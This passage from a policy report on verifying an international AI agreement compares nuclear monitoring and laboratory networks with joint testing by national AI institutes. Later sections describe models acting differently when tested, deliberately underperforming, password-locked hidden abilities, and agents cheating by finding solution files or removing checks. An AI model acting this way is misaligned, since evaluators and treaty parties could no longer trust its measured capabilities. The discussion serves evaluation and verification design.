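| Choosing the samples | Rival state or international team | Use a random method that neither side controls |
| Witnessing the reference recordings and testing the monitors | Rival state or international team | Keep a joint record of each test |

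The host state's institute is best placed to do the routine work. Its staff speak the language, can reach the site within hours and probably have security clearance already. But most AI institutes specialise in testing models and know little about electricity meters. They could work with national measurement institutes such as NIST, which regularly calibrate precise instruments.

A foreign team would need to check the instruments' calibration. If the main meter at a 200 MW site reads 5% too low, 10 MW goes unrecorded, enough to power 5,000 chips. The team could find the error in a day by attaching its own meter to the same cable, so it would not need to be stationed at the site.

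A third state would be a useful host for recomputation because both rivals would have to trust the building, and neither would want it on the other's territory. A cluster of 1,000 chips draws about 2 MW, which many countries could easily supply. Finding a suitable host may be harder, because even Singapore, which is on good terms with the United States and China, would have to protect some of the world's most valuable models from both countries' intelligence services. Baker and colleagues warn that third-party verifiers may take longer to set up than direct checks between two rivals and would lack the major powers' intelligence capabilities.

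The rival state has to take part wherever a dishonest host could control which evidence is produced. If the host chose which training segments to re-run, it could avoid the ones it had falsified. If it made the reference recordings alone, nobody else could know what the monitor had been trained to accept. An international team could do these jobs for the rival if the rival trusted it and could send some of its members. Baker and colleagues mention a possible compromise for staff interviews, in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries. The same arrangement might help with instruments, since a Brazilian or Swiss engineer on the permanent staff of the American or Chinese institute could attend every repair without the delay of arranging a diplomatic visit.

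## Having several laboratories test the same sample or the same model

A host state's institute can do much of the routine verification work if other states can check its results. Nuclear verification has an established way to do this when the evidence is small enough to post. Laboratories in several countries analyse the same sample, and the organisation that sent it compares their results. An AI model is easier to copy than a dust sample, so institutes in ten countries could in principle test the same model on the same day.

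The reference agreement counts only compute, so its parties would need such tests only if they later added capability limits like those that Altman and Brockman propose.

### The test-ban laboratories

The test-ban treaty names 16 laboratories to support the radionuclide stations. Rozmaric, Nizamska and colleagues report in *Role of the Radionuclide Laboratories in the IMS Network* that by July 2025 the CTBTO had certified 14 of them to analyse the particles that stations collect on filters. Five of the 14 could also analyse radioactive xenon.

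Each station measures its own filters and sends the readings to Vienna. A laboratory then measures some of the filters again, more precisely, and charges the CTBTO a fee for each one. It can also measure filters for a station whose detector has failed. Between January 2006 and July 2025 the laboratories analysed 4,587 particle samples. About 3,700 were routine checks on the stations, and only 176 had the CTBTO's highest alert level. That level means the station had found several unexpected man-made substances, at least one of them produced by fission. The CTBTO normally has two laboratories analyse each filter at that level. The routine checks keep the laboratories in practice for these rare cases.

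The CTBTO certifies laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for testing laboratories, and its own requirements. The standard requires a laboratory to show that its staff are competent, its methods work, its instruments agree with recognised references, and it knows how large its errors are. The CTBTO then checks the laboratory in two ways.

One is a yearly proficiency test, in which every laboratory has to identify the radioactive substances in a sample and measure how much of each there is. Organisers of proficiency tests in many fields score each answer like this:

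z = (reported value − known value) ÷ acceptable spread

A score between −2 and 2 is usually a pass, and a score above 3 or below −3 is a failure. If the known value is 100 and the acceptable spread is 5, a laboratory that reports 108 scores 1.6 and passes, while one that reports 117 scores 3.4 and fails. Over the last ten years, 95% of results in the CTBTO's particle tests have passed.

The other check is a visit, normally every three years. CTBTO inspectors usually find 10 to 20 things for the laboratory to correct, which takes two to six months. The laboratories nearly always pass their tests, so the visits evidently reveal problems that the test samples don't.

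One of the CTBTO's 16 laboratories belongs to AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, and another belongs to the Russian defence ministry. Few governments would trust either laboratory alone about a suspected nuclear test, but they don't need to as long as the CTBTO keeps testing its laboratories with known samples and can send part of a suspicious filter to a laboratory in another country.

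### The path of a swipe

The IAEA's swipes need more protection than the CTBTO's filters because they come from inside a particular state's plants. Wagman describes in *Life cycle of a sample* how an inspector picks up a clean, packaged sampling kit before the trip and wipes a surface at the plant with a cloth. The inspector normally takes several swipes in the same place so that more than one laboratory can receive one.

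The swipes go first to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. According to the IAEA Bulletin (2016), the staff relabel them to hide the country and place of collection. They screen each swipe for radioactivity and for the main elements on it, then send it to laboratories in member states. They also add blind controls, which are samples prepared by the IAEA. A laboratory can't take special care with the controls because they look like all the other samples, and it can't skew a result to help an ally or hurt a rival because it doesn't know which country a swipe came from.

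The laboratory may dissolve the whole swipe and measure the uranium and plutonium in it, which is called bulk analysis, or it may look for single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure each one. Suppose a swipe carries 1,000 uranium particles enriched to 4% and one of the same size enriched to 60%. Bulk analysis would give an average of 4.06%, which looks like ordinary reactor fuel, but the single 60% particle is strong evidence of something the plant has not declared. The laboratory reports its measurements to the IAEA, which compares them with the other laboratories' results and with the controls before it looks up where the swipe came from.

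Even when the laboratories agree, their results may not show what happened. In 2003, swipe samples from Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment. The IAEA needed about two years, and samples of centrifuge parts from Pakistan, to conclude that this was probably true of most of the particles.

### Too few laboratories

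In 2024 the network had 25 qualified laboratories in twelve member states, plus the European Commission's, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* by three IAEA officials, Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024). SRNL, an American member, lists 26 laboratories in 14 countries, including seven American laboratories, on its page *Network of Analytical Laboratories*. Britain has two, at Preston and at AWE's site in Aldermaston, according to UKNNL's *Recognised on the World Stage* (2026).

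Seibersdorf analyses nearly all the samples of nuclear material but can handle at most a fifth of the environmental samples, such as swipes. Environmental samples doubled in a decade, from about 300 to about 600 a year, while the network hardly grew. Balsley and colleagues report that, as a result, the average sample took a month longer in 2024 than in 2019. The IAEA has asked its existing laboratories to do more and is looking for new ones, but qualifying a laboratory typically takes two to five years.

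The same bottleneck would do much more harm to an AI network. Uranium dust found this year will be just as informative next year, but within two years a developer may replace the model an institute is waiting to test. The network would therefore have to qualify its institutes before it needed them, and for general testing methods rather than for a particular model.

### Three joint exercises

The AI institutes have practised testing the same model, though not yet as often or as strictly as the nuclear laboratories. In a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download the numbers that make it up. The institutes used well-known public tests, called benchmarks, because they wanted to compare methods rather than to learn anything new about the model.

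When three national teams tested the same model on a benchmark of school mathematics, Singapore measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

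The model scored 73.3% on a reading test in Britain, 77.5% in Singapore and 82.7% in the United States. Nobody had made a mistake. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving their instructions, while the others had used basic ones. The British score shows roughly what the model does when simply asked, and the American score is closer to what it can do with help. A treaty that limited capability would have to specify which of these the limit applied to.

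The second exercise, in February 2025, covered harmful requests in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different computing set-ups.

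A third model, the judge, decided whether each answer was acceptable, and native speakers checked its decisions. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In Japan's own figures, people found 81 of 400 answers from one model unacceptable, and the judge missed 40 of those 81. An overall disagreement rate of 10% can therefore mean that the judge misses about half of the unacceptable answers.

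The human reviewers weren't perfectly consistent either. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. A French annotator and an English one disagreed about whether nearly identical answers gave enough detail to be dangerous. Canada's team pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't test anything under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

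In the third exercise, in July 2025, the institutes tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. In one, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly fraudulent, and others gave the agent a chance to leak private information. One agent behaved safely in 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. This time there were two judge models, which disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases.

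The low pass rates partly reflect technical failures. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. Translation caused further failures, since a name could change in the task but not in the program that had to recognise it. Canada's team found that one agent leaked less in Farsi than in English, probably because it was worse at following the attacker's instructions in Farsi. The team expects the agent to become less safe as its Farsi improves.

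In the other set of tests, the British, Australian and European Union institutes gave two open-weight models hacking exercises in which the agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, so a program can mark the answer without a judge. The institutes changed one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text each model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, added almost no successes. Making the output more random lowered the scores of only one model. In 13% to 40% of the failed tasks, the agent had run into a fault in the practice system, such as a missing file, so the scores may have been too low.

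Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no published exercise by the network after the first three. They also found that the institutes leading those exercises ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya designed new tasks on fraud and Canada analysed several languages, but neither is documented as having run a model in any of the three. The records don't show whether this was their choice. Running the models matters for verification because an institute that only comments on results from Singapore can't confirm them independently.

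Some members have continued in smaller groups. In June 2026, the Singaporean and Korean institutes published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint test of whether agents mishandle sensitive data during 12 routine office tasks. Work in pairs is easier to organise, and both institutes had already run models themselves.

### What the institutes have agreed on

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Following it would have prevented most of the trouble in the pilot. It recommends that evaluators decide what they are measuring before they start, and record the exact model version, the company that hosts it, the instructions and the settings. They should also run each question several times, report the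 uncertainty, keep complete logs and check any judge model against human graders.

The document also covers the problem behind the American reading score. An evaluator who keeps revising the instructions until the model does well on a set of questions may only have found instructions that suit those questions. The network therefore recommends setting aside some questions, typically 20% to 30%, for the final score and not looking at them earlier.

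The document omits much of what a treaty would need. It covers only tests that a program or a model can mark, and it leaves out how to interpret the results. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. UK AISI's summary, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), says the members will next pay particular attention to agents. In February, the members had said they had no settled method for testing a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, rather than just the model inside it (UK AISI, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*).

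The network wrote the document as voluntary guidance for independent evaluators who advise businesses and governments. No institute has to pass a yearly test or admit visitors every three years. The members could add a proficiency test with little extra work, since they already have the models and software and already compare results.

### When two scores differ

Suppose two institutes put the same 200 questions to a model, and one reports a score of 41% and the other 48%. Even if both did everything correctly, their scores would vary by chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance, is:

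√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.41 × 0.59/200 + 0.48 × 0.52/200) ≈ 0.05

The gap of 7 points is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six, so it proves nothing about the model or either institute. Each institute would need about 800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points. If each followed the advice to keep only a quarter of its 200 questions for the final score, the standard error with those 50 questions would be 10 points.

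Two institutes can learn more from the same 200 questions by comparing the answers one at a time. The first institute's model got 82 right and the second's got 96. Suppose their results differ on only 30 questions, with the second model right on 22 of these and the first on 8. If only chance were at work, the 30 should split about evenly, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √30, or 5.5. The difference of 14 is 2.6 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. But if the results differ on 94 questions, split 54 to 40, the same difference is only 1.4 standard errors. Institutes that want to check each other should therefore exchange their answers to each question, not just their totals.

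Adding questions to a test reduces the effect of chance on the scores, but not the effect of differences in method. In the pilot's reading test, the American and British scores were 9.4 points apart, nearly 19 standard errors, because of the instructions. The two institutes' mathematics scores differed by 1.6 points, about two standard errors, even after correction. That gap might be due to chance or to a small difference in method that nobody found.

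Agents are harder to measure because they often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. On the easier of the two hacking benchmarks, Seah and colleagues found that one model solved 39 of the 79 tasks in only some of its ten attempts, and the other model did so with 45. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so about five attempts per task may be enough for tests like these.

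### A model with a known answer

The nuclear laboratories can calibrate their instruments because somebody can make a sample with known contents. SRNL runs one of three programmes in the world that the IAEA has qualified to make reference particles, which are a few thousandths of a millimetre across or less and contain known amounts of uranium and plutonium. No AI model comes with a certified list of its capabilities, so if every institute scores a model at about 60% on a biology test, they may all have missed the same hidden ability.

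The best substitute is probably a model with a planted ability. Researchers have trained models to do badly at a kind of task unless the prompt contains a password. The people who trained such a model know what it can do, but an institute that receives it doesn't. The organisers of a proficiency test could send each institute five models, two of them with a locked ability, and ask which two. A guess would be right one time in ten, so a few rounds would show which institutes are good at finding hidden abilities. The weakness is that an ability locked on purpose may be easier to find than one a model learned to conceal during ordinary training.

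To test judge models, a panel of people from several countries could agree on the right verdict for a few hundred answers, and each institute could run its judge on the same answers. The panel should not see the judges' verdicts. Japan's team recommended this kind of blind marking after the second exercise, because the annotators had been able to see both the model's name and the automatic verdict.

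### Keeping the sample the same

Two laboratories that receive swipes from the same ledge have nearly the same dust, but two institutes that test "the same model" may be testing different versions of it. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, companies that host a model may store its numbers less precisely to save memory, limit how much text it can read, or introduce software faults. These changes can alter what the model can do, and an overall score may not reveal them. The model's answers can also vary even when the evaluator sets randomness to zero, partly because the host processes requests in groups.

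Institutes can easily confirm that they are testing the same open-weight model. The organisers publish a short code calculated from the model's files, and each institute checks that its own copy gives the same code. The organisers also send out the testing software in one package with all the settings fixed. Every institute should use this package unchanged in the first run. In a second run, each institute could try to get the best performance it can from the model, which would show how much the results depend on the testers' skill.

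For several institutes to test the same closed model, the developer would have to freeze one version, host it on dedicated machines, and keep a copy in case somebody wants to repeat the test later. The institutes could then all use the same machines, but any fault in them would affect every institute's results. The network advises evaluators to try a few questions before starting and compare the results with published scores. This check catches accidental faults better than deliberate ones, because a developer that wanted to hide an ability could also publish a low score.

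The questions must stay fixed and secret. If a benchmark is public, its questions and answers may end up in the next model's training data, which would raise that model's score without improving its ability. The organisers could keep a private set of questions, use part of it each year and then retire that part.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

An inspector who takes a swipe sample at a plant knows where it came from. Institutes that test a model may not know whether it is the one in use, because the developer could give its customers or its own researchers a different one. The developer could also train the model further after the test.

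*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using a trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a chip that runs only software both sides have approved and keeps the data hidden from both. It could work as follows:

1. Before the test, the protected hardware calculates a code from the model's files and its software, and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip.
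2. The institutes run their tests on that model and record the code with the results.
3. The machines that serve customers or staff calculate the code in the same way whenever they load a model.
4. Inspectors compare the codes. If one is different, the developer has changed something and has to explain it or repeat the test.

The institutes never see the model's files, and the developer need not see the test questions. Nvidia's recent chips already have a form of this protection. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded state, and verification for a treaty would have to withstand attacks by states. Anyone who extracts the key from a chip can sign any code.

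Matching codes also don't show what is running on machines that inspectors don't know about. A developer could run the tested model in one building and a stronger one in another, so this check works only if inspectors have already found all the large clusters. Developers update their models often, and if every small change required a new round of tests, the institutes would soon have a backlog like the IAEA's. A treaty could allow minor updates without retesting for a few months and require a new test after any large amount of further training, which the compute records should show.

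Inspectors could check models on public sale more cheaply by opening ordinary customer accounts, sending the same questions that they put to the tested model, and seeing whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. This requires neither permission nor special chips. It would probably miss small changes, and it doesn't work for a model that a company or an army uses only internally. For those, inspectors could re-run a sample of logged requests on a trusted cluster, as they would with training.

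### Models that behave differently under test

An AI model, unlike a uranium sample, may behave differently when something in its instructions suggests a test. In the third joint exercise, one agent agreed to invent a false identity for an official application and described the task as an "exercise" with a fictional character. In English alone, Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases for one agent and five for the other. Unrealistic tools explained many but not all of these cases.

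An agent that thinks a task is imaginary may do something it would refuse to do if it believed the task was real, so the test can make it look worse than it is. The opposite error is more dangerous. A model might hold back during a test because its developer trained it to, or because it learned in training that some results have consequences. According to the best practice document, a model that never mentions being tested may still be aware of it, and measuring unspoken awareness is an open research problem.

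Institutes can reduce the problem but not remove it. They can make the tools and files look real, search the logs for remarks about testing, and run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. If the developer allows it, they can also briefly train a copy of the model on examples of the task. In experiments with password-locked models, a few good examples have often restored the hidden ability. This is perhaps the strongest remedy for capability tests, but it requires much deeper access than most institutes now have.

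Models can also score too highly by cheating. Some have found the solution file in the testing environment, looked up the answers online or removed the part of a program that checks their work. Evaluators can usually discover this by reading the logs. Once they have ruled out cheating, a high score is good evidence of ability, because a model can't break into a practice system without being able to do so. A low score is much weaker evidence of inability, since it may reflect poor instructions, a broken tool or a model that deliberately underperformed.

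Swipes have the same asymmetry, because inspectors learn a great deal from one highly enriched particle and little from a clean swipe. But a state that has promised to stay below a capability limit will want low scores, so its own institute has little reason to try hard for high ones. A rival's institute, or one that the rival chooses, should therefore be allowed to try to get the highest score it can. The parties should then use the highest score that passes a check for cheating, not the average.

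### Which tests many institutes could share

The tests differ greatly in how many institutes could run them and in how far a rival could believe the results.

| Test | Who could run it | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with fixed answers, on an open-weight model | Nearly any institute | Differences in instructions and settings |
| Hacking exercises with a hidden text to find | Institutes with engineers and enough computing power | Faults in the practice systems |
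| Harmful requests in many languages | Institutes with native speakers | Judges and people disagree |
| Any capability test on a closed model | A few institutes that both the developer and the rival accept | Access, and proof that it is the model in use |
| Tests that involve dangerous biology | A few institutes with cleared staff | The questions themselves are sensitive |
| How a model tends to behave when nobody is checking | No institute yet, as evidence for a treaty | The model may behave differently under test |

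Hacking exercises are the most promising choice for a first proficiency test. They test an ability governments care about, and the answers are right or wrong in every language. Three institutes have already run the same set of exercises. Before the test, the institutes would need to repair the practice systems and confirm that every task has a solution.

Tests in many languages are valuable for other reasons, and smaller institutes can contribute something to them that the large ones lack. The network has no Indian member, and in the third exercise the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, as Adan and colleagues point out. They recommend that each participant have direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work. This would also help verification, because more institutes in the network could repeat a test from beginning to end.

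For a closed frontier model, three institutes would probably be enough: the developer's own national institute, one chosen by the rival state, and one from a third country. Others could qualify by testing open-weight models and serve as replacements. As with the joint trials of monitoring methods, a Chinese institute could run these qualifying tests on its own chips and publish its answers to each question on the agreed day.

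## Sharing the data without giving away secrets

Institutes that test an open-weight model can publish every answer, because anyone could run the same test. Readings from inside a data centre are more sensitive. The parties to the reference agreement would need enough of these readings to believe each other's declarations, but each would want to share as little as possible. Nuclear verification bodies have solved this problem in two opposite ways. The test-ban organisation, the CTBTO, sends its monitoring data to every signatory, while the IAEA keeps nearly everything it learns confidential.

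### From the station to the government

When the ground moves at an IMS station, the equipment records the motion, adds the time from GPS satellites and attaches a digital signature. The data then travel to Vienna by satellite, mobile network, internet or cable. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, they should arrive within seconds.

The IDC's software issues its first list of events after an hour, using data from the primary seismic and underwater stations. The IDC can then ask the auxiliary seismic stations for recordings, and sends out fuller lists after four and six hours. Analysts check the results and publish their bulletin within two days. Radioactive particles and gas take longer to detect, because the wind may take weeks to carry them to a station, and sampling, measurement and processing add at least two days.

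Governments receive the raw recordings as well as the bulletins. The treaty text published by CTBTO gives every party a right to "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to all stored data. Parties can also ask for the techniques the IDC used. A government that distrusts the IDC's analysis can therefore analyze the recordings itself.

In 2025 the network carried an average of 36 gigabytes of data and reports a day, according to the CTBTO. That is about as much as the current sensor on one AI chip would record at the rate Kimpson used. The communication links were available 96.6% of the time, against a target of 99.5%. Long power cuts and maintenance at some stations caused most of the shortfall. Excluding those stations, availability was 99.6%.

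### Why rivals believe each other's readings

IMS stations sign their readings much as the IAEA's shared instruments do. The equipment calculates a short code from each reading and encrypts it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can decrypt the code and check it against the reading they received.

Two partners could manage by sharing a single secret key, but anyone who can use it to check a reading can also forge one. If 187 signatories shared the key, nobody would know which of them had forged a reading. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, recommended public keys for treaties with many parties. Draelos also called for signatures on the commands sent to stations, tamper protection for the sensors, and a short-term archive of the data in *Initial CTBT international monitoring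 system security findings and recommendations*.

CTBTO trains the host's own station operators to generate the keys and to request the certificates that link each key to its station. A signature therefore protects a reading well against anyone who intercepts it on the way to Vienna, but its protection against the host depends on the tamper-proofing. A host could sign invented data if it extracted the private key, or produce misleading readings without the key by feeding clean air into a radionuclide sampler.

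Other stations make such forgery risky. A seismic station has to send its data within seconds, before the host can know what stations abroad have recorded. If the host played back an old, quiet recording, the next large earthquake would expose the forgery because it would appear in other stations' data but not in the host's. Different kinds of station can also fill gaps in each other's coverage. *Putting the CTBT into practice* gives the example of the Arctic and the Mediterranean, where there is little underwater coverage but seismometers on land can detect signals that pass from the sea into the ground.

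Radionuclide stations overlap less, because a plume of radioactive air passes over only some of them. If the wind keeps the plume inside one country for several days, that country's stations may have the best evidence.

### Five silent stations

The Russian outages of 2019 followed an explosion on 8 August at Nyonoksa, on the White Sea coast, that killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. Outside experts think Russia was testing a missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. The radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data on 10 August, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) reports that these stations were the closest to the explosion and stopped just before particles from it were likely to arrive.

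The Moscow Times (2019) also reported that the stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped sending data on 13 August. Webb (2019) found in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* that only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were sending data by then. The fifth station not sending data was apparently Peleduy, which nobody had mentioned publicly until it and Bilibino resumed on 20 August.

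Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". But Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that sending the data was "strictly voluntary" and that the CTBTO's mandate didn't cover the development of weapons. Lassina Zerbo, who headed the CTBTO, avoided accusing anyone. When the two stations came back online, he praised the Russian operators' "excellent cooperation" and said they were sending the missing data.

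American experts were more suspicious. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought Russia probably wanted to hide technical details of the engine, and said that was not a legitimate reason to cut off the data. Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told DW, the German broadcaster, that the stations had probably kept recording without passing on the results.

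Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, reports a calculation by Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would fail independently within days. As a rough illustration, if each of the seven stations had a 5% chance of failing in a given week, at least five would fail in the same week about once in 170,000 weeks. But the calculation covers only independent faults. One fault in a shared network could have silenced all five stations, and Bilibino, in the far east, was outside the area that Zerbo's simulation covered. Even so, the timing at Dubna and Kirov makes a deliberate shutdown the more likely explanation.

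The shutdown, if it was one, didn't hide everything. Russia's weather service later reported four radioactive isotopes in nearby Severodvinsk, which confirmed that the accident involved nuclear fission. According to Pollack, the isotopes weren't enough to reveal much more about the engine.

Ryabkov had a point about the law, because the treaty's duty to send data doesn't bind anyone until the treaty is in force. He also had a point about secrecy, because the treaty bans nuclear explosions, not reactor-powered missiles, and lets a party protect confidential information unrelated to the ban. But the same air sample can contain evidence of a bomb or of a missile engine, so a host can't withhold data about one without withholding data about the other.

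An AI agreement would have to specify how long an instrument may go without transmitting. The example cluster of 100,000 chips performs about 8.6×10^24 operations a day, less than 1% of the reference agreement's threshold. If its meter was out of contact as often as the CTBTO's links were in 2025, about 12 days of data would be missing each year, during which the cluster could complete roughly a tenth of a 10^27-operation run. That would be tolerable at one site, but not if ten sites stopped transmitting at the same time. The agreement should require each instrument to keep a signed archive and give inspectors a right to visit when a gap exceeds a few days. Otherwise the parties would have the same argument as in 2019 about whether the network was really down.

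### Why the IAEA shares so little

The model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, forbids the IAEA from passing on what it learns to "any State, organization or person". The text is in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The agreement makes narrow exceptions for the agency's governing board and for staff who need the information for their work. The agency may also publish summaries of the material under safeguards if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. The IAEA's agreement with Iran has the same secrecy rule.

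The IAEA may ask for only the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors have to study the documents on the state's premises, and the state must keep them available there for further inspection.

The two organisations differ mainly because of where they get their evidence. A seismometer in Kazakhstan records waves from every direction, and most of its data reveal nothing about Kazakhstan's secrets, whereas IAEA inspectors go inside particular plants. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that the agency's founding statute provides for access "at all times to all places and data" needed to account for nuclear material, and to the people who work with it. Individual agreements set narrower terms, but inspectors can still see how a company enriches uranium. Sending that information to all the IAEA's members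 would help some of them build the weapons the agency is trying to prevent.

The test-ban treaty also has stricter confidentiality rules for information gathered once inspectors enter a country. After an on-site inspection, the inspected state would have 48 hours to comment on the draft report and identify information that it considers unrelated to the inspection and wants kept within the CTBTO. The organisation's head would then accept its changes wherever possible. An AI agreement would need both approaches, because satellite images could be shared like seismic data, while power readings from a company's cluster would need protection like an inspector's notes.

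### What compliance data can give away

Coe and Vaynman (2020) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals could save the cost of an arms race by agreeing on its likely result beforehand, yet seldom do. They argue that monitoring is the main obstacle, because a state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers its security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* describes the danger as revealing "other capabilities or targets".

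Some technologies are harder than others to inspect without exposing secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Daley, the Canadian professor who wrote about joint trials, uses this work to compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose, so outsiders can count silos without learning much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector checking which one it makes may see a company's trade secrets.

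A large AI cluster is easy to see, but it can be used for many purposes, both civilian and military. A rival that knew how many chips a country had and where they were could estimate how much computing the country could switch to military work in a crisis, and which buildings to attack first. Outage records could show a saboteur which power line or cooling plant to target. Power readings could reveal how long a company lets a failing experiment run, which competitors would value even if they never saw the model.

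One remedy is to separate the sensitive work physically. The good practices listed by Harack and colleagues include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. If a country's intelligence agencies used their own clusters, inspectors could examine a commercial cluster without learning anything about espionage. But the reference agreement covers every large cluster, so the secret ones would still need to be checked in some way.

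### How a better detector can make agreement harder

Daley argued in August 2026 that improvements in AI could make this bargain harder to reach. Software that finds a forbidden training run in a set of readings can also find other information there, and it can combine the readings with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. A government also has to worry about what a rival's future systems might extract from data it hands over today.

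Suppose inspectors need at least one power reading an hour to detect a hidden run, and a company is willing to provide up to one a minute. Any rate in between suits both. Now suppose better software lets inspectors manage with one reading a day, but also lets a rival learn so much from the readings that the company will provide only one a week. No rate is then acceptable to both sides, even though detection has improved.

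Daley expects a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying restricts the data, which leaves the other side with more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a seismologist's estimate, and every inspection was also a chance to spy.

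*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) illustrates how inspectors' uncertainty depends on the data they can access. If they only measure a cluster's power draw and check the numerical precision it uses, they can't rule out a large amount of hidden computing. They can reduce that amount by re-running the declared work on their own hardware, but this requires access to the work. The amount is itself uncertain because one of the main figures used to calculate it is estimated from chip physics rather than measured.

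Daley shows that better analysis can reduce the room for agreement, but doesn't show that it usually does. In the example, the deal would have survived if the company's caution had increased only slightly. Better ways of verifying missiles helped the superpowers agree in 1987, and satellites let them count silos without entering them. The effect on agreement depends on whether new software improves detection faster than it improves spying, and nobody has measured this for AI clusters.

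Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what others have collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they don't need isn't enough. The leak tests he wants in joint trials should therefore cover repeated questions and attempts to combine the answers with other data. He admits that it is still conjecture whether this can work against a determined state.

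### Answering only yes or no

The simplest filter would analyse the readings on site and report only whether the cluster had kept to its declaration. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a similar filter for nuclear inspections. The equipment would measure a piece of a nuclear weapon behind a barrier and show inspectors only a green or red light. They demonstrated it but never put it into regular use.

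A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but a rival who can choose the questions needs only a few answers to learn a lot. Suppose a site's load could be anything from 0 to 200 MW. The rival first asks whether the load is above 100 MW. If the answer is yes, it asks about 150 MW, and it keeps halving the range with each question. After ten answers it knows the load to within 0.2 MW. The parties should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone may ask them. Even the answers to a fixed question can reveal secrets, because a daily answer about whether a cluster was busy would show when each large experiment began.

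A false alarm would also force an honest site to open some of its records to clear itself. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation of a power meter, 3 of 2,000 honest sites raised an alarm within a day. If that rate held every day, about 42% of honest sites would raise at least one false alarm in a year.

Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six small verification tasks. This is good evidence that engineers can design systems that disclose little, but it doesn't show that a whole system would protect secrets for years while a foreign intelligence service tried to exploit it. A passing result is also useless unless both sides trust the machine that produced it.

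### Processing the data in a sealed room

The IAEA's practice of studying sensitive designs on the owner's premises is the oldest form of this idea. The documents stay there, but inspectors can still remember what they have read. Harack and colleagues propose a trusted data centre where a computer would process the secret data instead. Both sides would approve the program beforehand, the owner would supply the data, and only the agreed result would come out.

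Computers can run an open program on secret data, but it is doubtful whether two rival states could both be sure that the building and its chips had no hidden way to send data out. Baker and colleagues say their small trusted clusters still have to be built.

Even the approved result could reveal a secret. If a program takes longer to analyse a larger model, the timing of its result indicates something about the model's size. The room should therefore release results at fixed times and in a fixed format.

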